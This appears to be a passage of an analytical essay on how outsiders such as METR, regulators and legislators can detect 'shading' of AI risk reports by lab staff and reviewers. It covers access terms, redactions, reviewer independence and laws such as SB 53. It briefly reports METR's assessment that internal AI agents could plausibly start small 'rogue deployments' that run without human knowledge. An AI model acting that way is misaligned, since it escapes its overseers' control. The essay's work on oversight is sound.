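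To detect shading in a staff survey, an outsider needs the exact questions and each person's answer from before any discussion. The final count from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey, for example, did not show that five people had first answered differently.

Private interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down, but they are a poor way to find something few people know. Suppose 3 of a lab's 100 safety staff know that a colleague softened a finding, and an outsider interviews 15 of the 100 at random. The chance of interviewing at least one of the three is 39%. If each of them would mention it only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to 21%. The outsider can improve these odds by choosing people who worked on the report, but the odds may get worse if the company chooses whom to interview.

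Employees who believe their own shaded conclusions also have nothing to confess. An interviewer might learn more by asking them which result they thought their leaders wanted and when they first got that impression. They can answer these questions without accusing themselves or anyone else.

### What have reviewers been allowed to see and publish?

Much of what the public knows about this kind of access comes from METR, which describes the terms of its reviews in some detail. Those terms differ a good deal across four reviews from 2026.

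| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research section of Anthropic's February report | Survey questions, an internal review, summaries of the follow-ups | Veto or redact the review |
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models, private information about their abilities and monitoring | Withhold private information, or withdraw without public notice |
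| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact the review |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data, about 15 staff interviews, the private August report | Redact private information |

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged afterward that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. When METR reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

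When METR reviewed the February report, it could read the survey questions but saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, where any pressure would have occurred. It had to rely on Anthropic's account of those conversations.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements in March and a draft in April, then prepared two versions of the review. One covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the other accounts for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends reading the original version. That is good advice, because someone who reads only the updated one could miss how seriously METR took the miscounted survey answer.

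METR's report on the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to stop. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the text a model produces while working toward an answer.

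No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not tell the public.

Because of this *silent exit* option, the companies that remained might look better than the industry as a whole, since a company that disliked its private findings would have had the most reason to leave. Outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. The companies could also remove details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

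### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The longest review ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR staffed it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and how staff used AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's performance.

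Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but did not stop METR from stating its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

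METR was therefore in a much better position than the public to notice shading. It could compare the private and public versions of the August report, but it doesn't mention the earlier drafts, where shading between staff and executives might show, in its published descriptions of its access. Its task was to estimate how much AI was speeding up research, so it probably didn't spend many of its 15 interviews asking what staff thought their bosses wanted to hear.

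Outsiders can learn little about shading from a finished report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work on the August report as relatively lightweight and based only on the report's internal version. Reviewers in that position can find a bad argument, but they can't learn that someone decided not to run a test unless the report mentions it.

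Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access" to help close the gap between what evaluators know and what the company knows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. People who spend months in an office may hear things that nobody would say in a scheduled interview, such as a complaint over lunch that a paragraph was removed from a report.

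On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. It presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

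Giving a few reviewers more access doesn't help everyone else judge their work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly because this makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. About six weeks later, METR, where Cotra works, had to publish its findings on Anthropic without most of its best evidence. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors was reasonable, but the redactions meant the public had to trust METR's judgment.

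Cotra also thinks that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. This also makes shading harder to detect. If a company calls a risk "very low" without giving a number, an evaluator can privately raise their estimate from 0.1% to 2% and leave the report's wording the same.

### What does the law cover?

Most of the relevant laws are aimed at companies that hide incidents or punish employees for speaking up. Of the four measures below, only the European one directly addresses whether staff feel free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

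The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of its measures is for them to promote a healthy risk culture. Examples in the code include letting staff challenge decisions about risk and giving risk assessors enough independence, and the right incentives, to assess risks without bias. Other examples are surveying staff anonymously about whether they are comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against those who do.

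The code's examples cover shading fairly well on paper, but they would be hard to enforce because they are only examples, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company's incentives had biased a particular report. An anonymous survey could also find that everyone feels comfortable at a company where all the employees sincerely share the boss's optimism.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, includes a section on risk culture and a commitment to keep detailed records throughout a model's life. Under the template, companies also give independent evaluators access to a model's most capable versions, including ones with few safeguards, and to its reasoning. That would let outsiders repeat a test, but they would need other kinds of access to learn how the company's staff had interpreted it.

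Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement addresses concealment, but an employee who sincerely decides that an awkward event is a minor malfunction may never trigger the deadline.

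SB 53 also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for them. These protections would probably cover an evaluator who reported that a manager had hidden a dangerous result, but an evaluator who thought a summary was somewhat too optimistic would have trouble pointing to either a violation or a specific danger.

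The provision of SB 53 most relevant to shading bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, a report could break this rule even if every sentence in it were true. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption closely fits the statements of someone who has talked themselves into a defensible but overly reassuring conclusion. It's hard to see how legislators could have avoided this without punishing honest mistakes.

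New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027, deals with concealment but barely touches shading. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, and lets the state's attorney general sue them over missing reports or false statements. The deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but in both states someone at the company first has to decide that an incident happened. Legislators removed whistleblower protections from an earlier version of the bill, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

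Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could seek reinstatement and back pay if their employer retaliated. This would help someone who already wants to speak up, but it wouldn't change much for someone who softens a paragraph because disagreeing with the boss is unpleasant, since that person hasn't faced retaliation and has nothing to report.

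Legal protection may also have little effect if a company has taught its employees to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine AI companies on governance and accountability, a category that includes their whistleblowing policies and track records. Anthropic did best with a B, and four companies failed. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the institute said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A Meta employee deciding how bluntly to write a report would probably learn more from how the company had treated its critics than from the policy.

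### Do the reviewers anticipate what labs want?

Outside reviewers have their own reasons to be agreeable. Even if nobody makes a threat, they may worry about being invited back, just as an evaluator at a lab may worry about a promotion.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't really independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

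METR has some protection against financial pressure. It says it is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, and it took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment of AI's effect on research, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. METR depends more on access, because it can't study a company's internal models without the company's permission. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices on its computers arguably does depend on it operationally.

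METR has been unusually candid about how its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the four-company pilot. It wrote that this reliance influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

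If the companies hadn't asked for these things, METR was acting on what it thought they wanted, which is anticipatory compliance. This may be the best-documented example in AI risk assessment, although METR disclosed it and stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is also normal editing. The worry is that a reviewer might demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones.

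Reviewers can be influenced less obviously by learning the preferred conclusion before they look at the evidence, as some of the auditors in Wilks's experiment did. This is almost unavoidable when they review a finished risk report, but an embedded team could prevent it by writing down its own estimate before asking what the company thinks.

METR's published disagreements are the best evidence against the charge that it defers to labs. It called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in November it questioned the company's public claim to be below its acceleration threshold. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have little reason to publish either criticism. Anthropic also gave METR far more access after the first criticism than before it, so disagreeing doesn't seem to have hurt METR.

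This is fairly strong evidence against simple flattery but weaker evidence against shading, because a shaded review can still be critical. In both cases METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR would have written the same thing if the risk really was low, and it had independent reasons to believe it was. But a reviewer anxious to keep its access might also criticize a lab's methods while accepting its conclusion. Only a case in which a reviewer believed a risk was unacceptable would show whether the reviewer would say so, and whether the lab would let it keep its access.

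Reviewers who don't need the lab's goodwill would face less of this pressure. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full METR report along with what the company's leaders know. A subpoena could also cover the drafts and messages that reviewers haven't mentioned receiving. It would work best the first time, before staff at every lab started writing emails on the assumption that Congress might read them.
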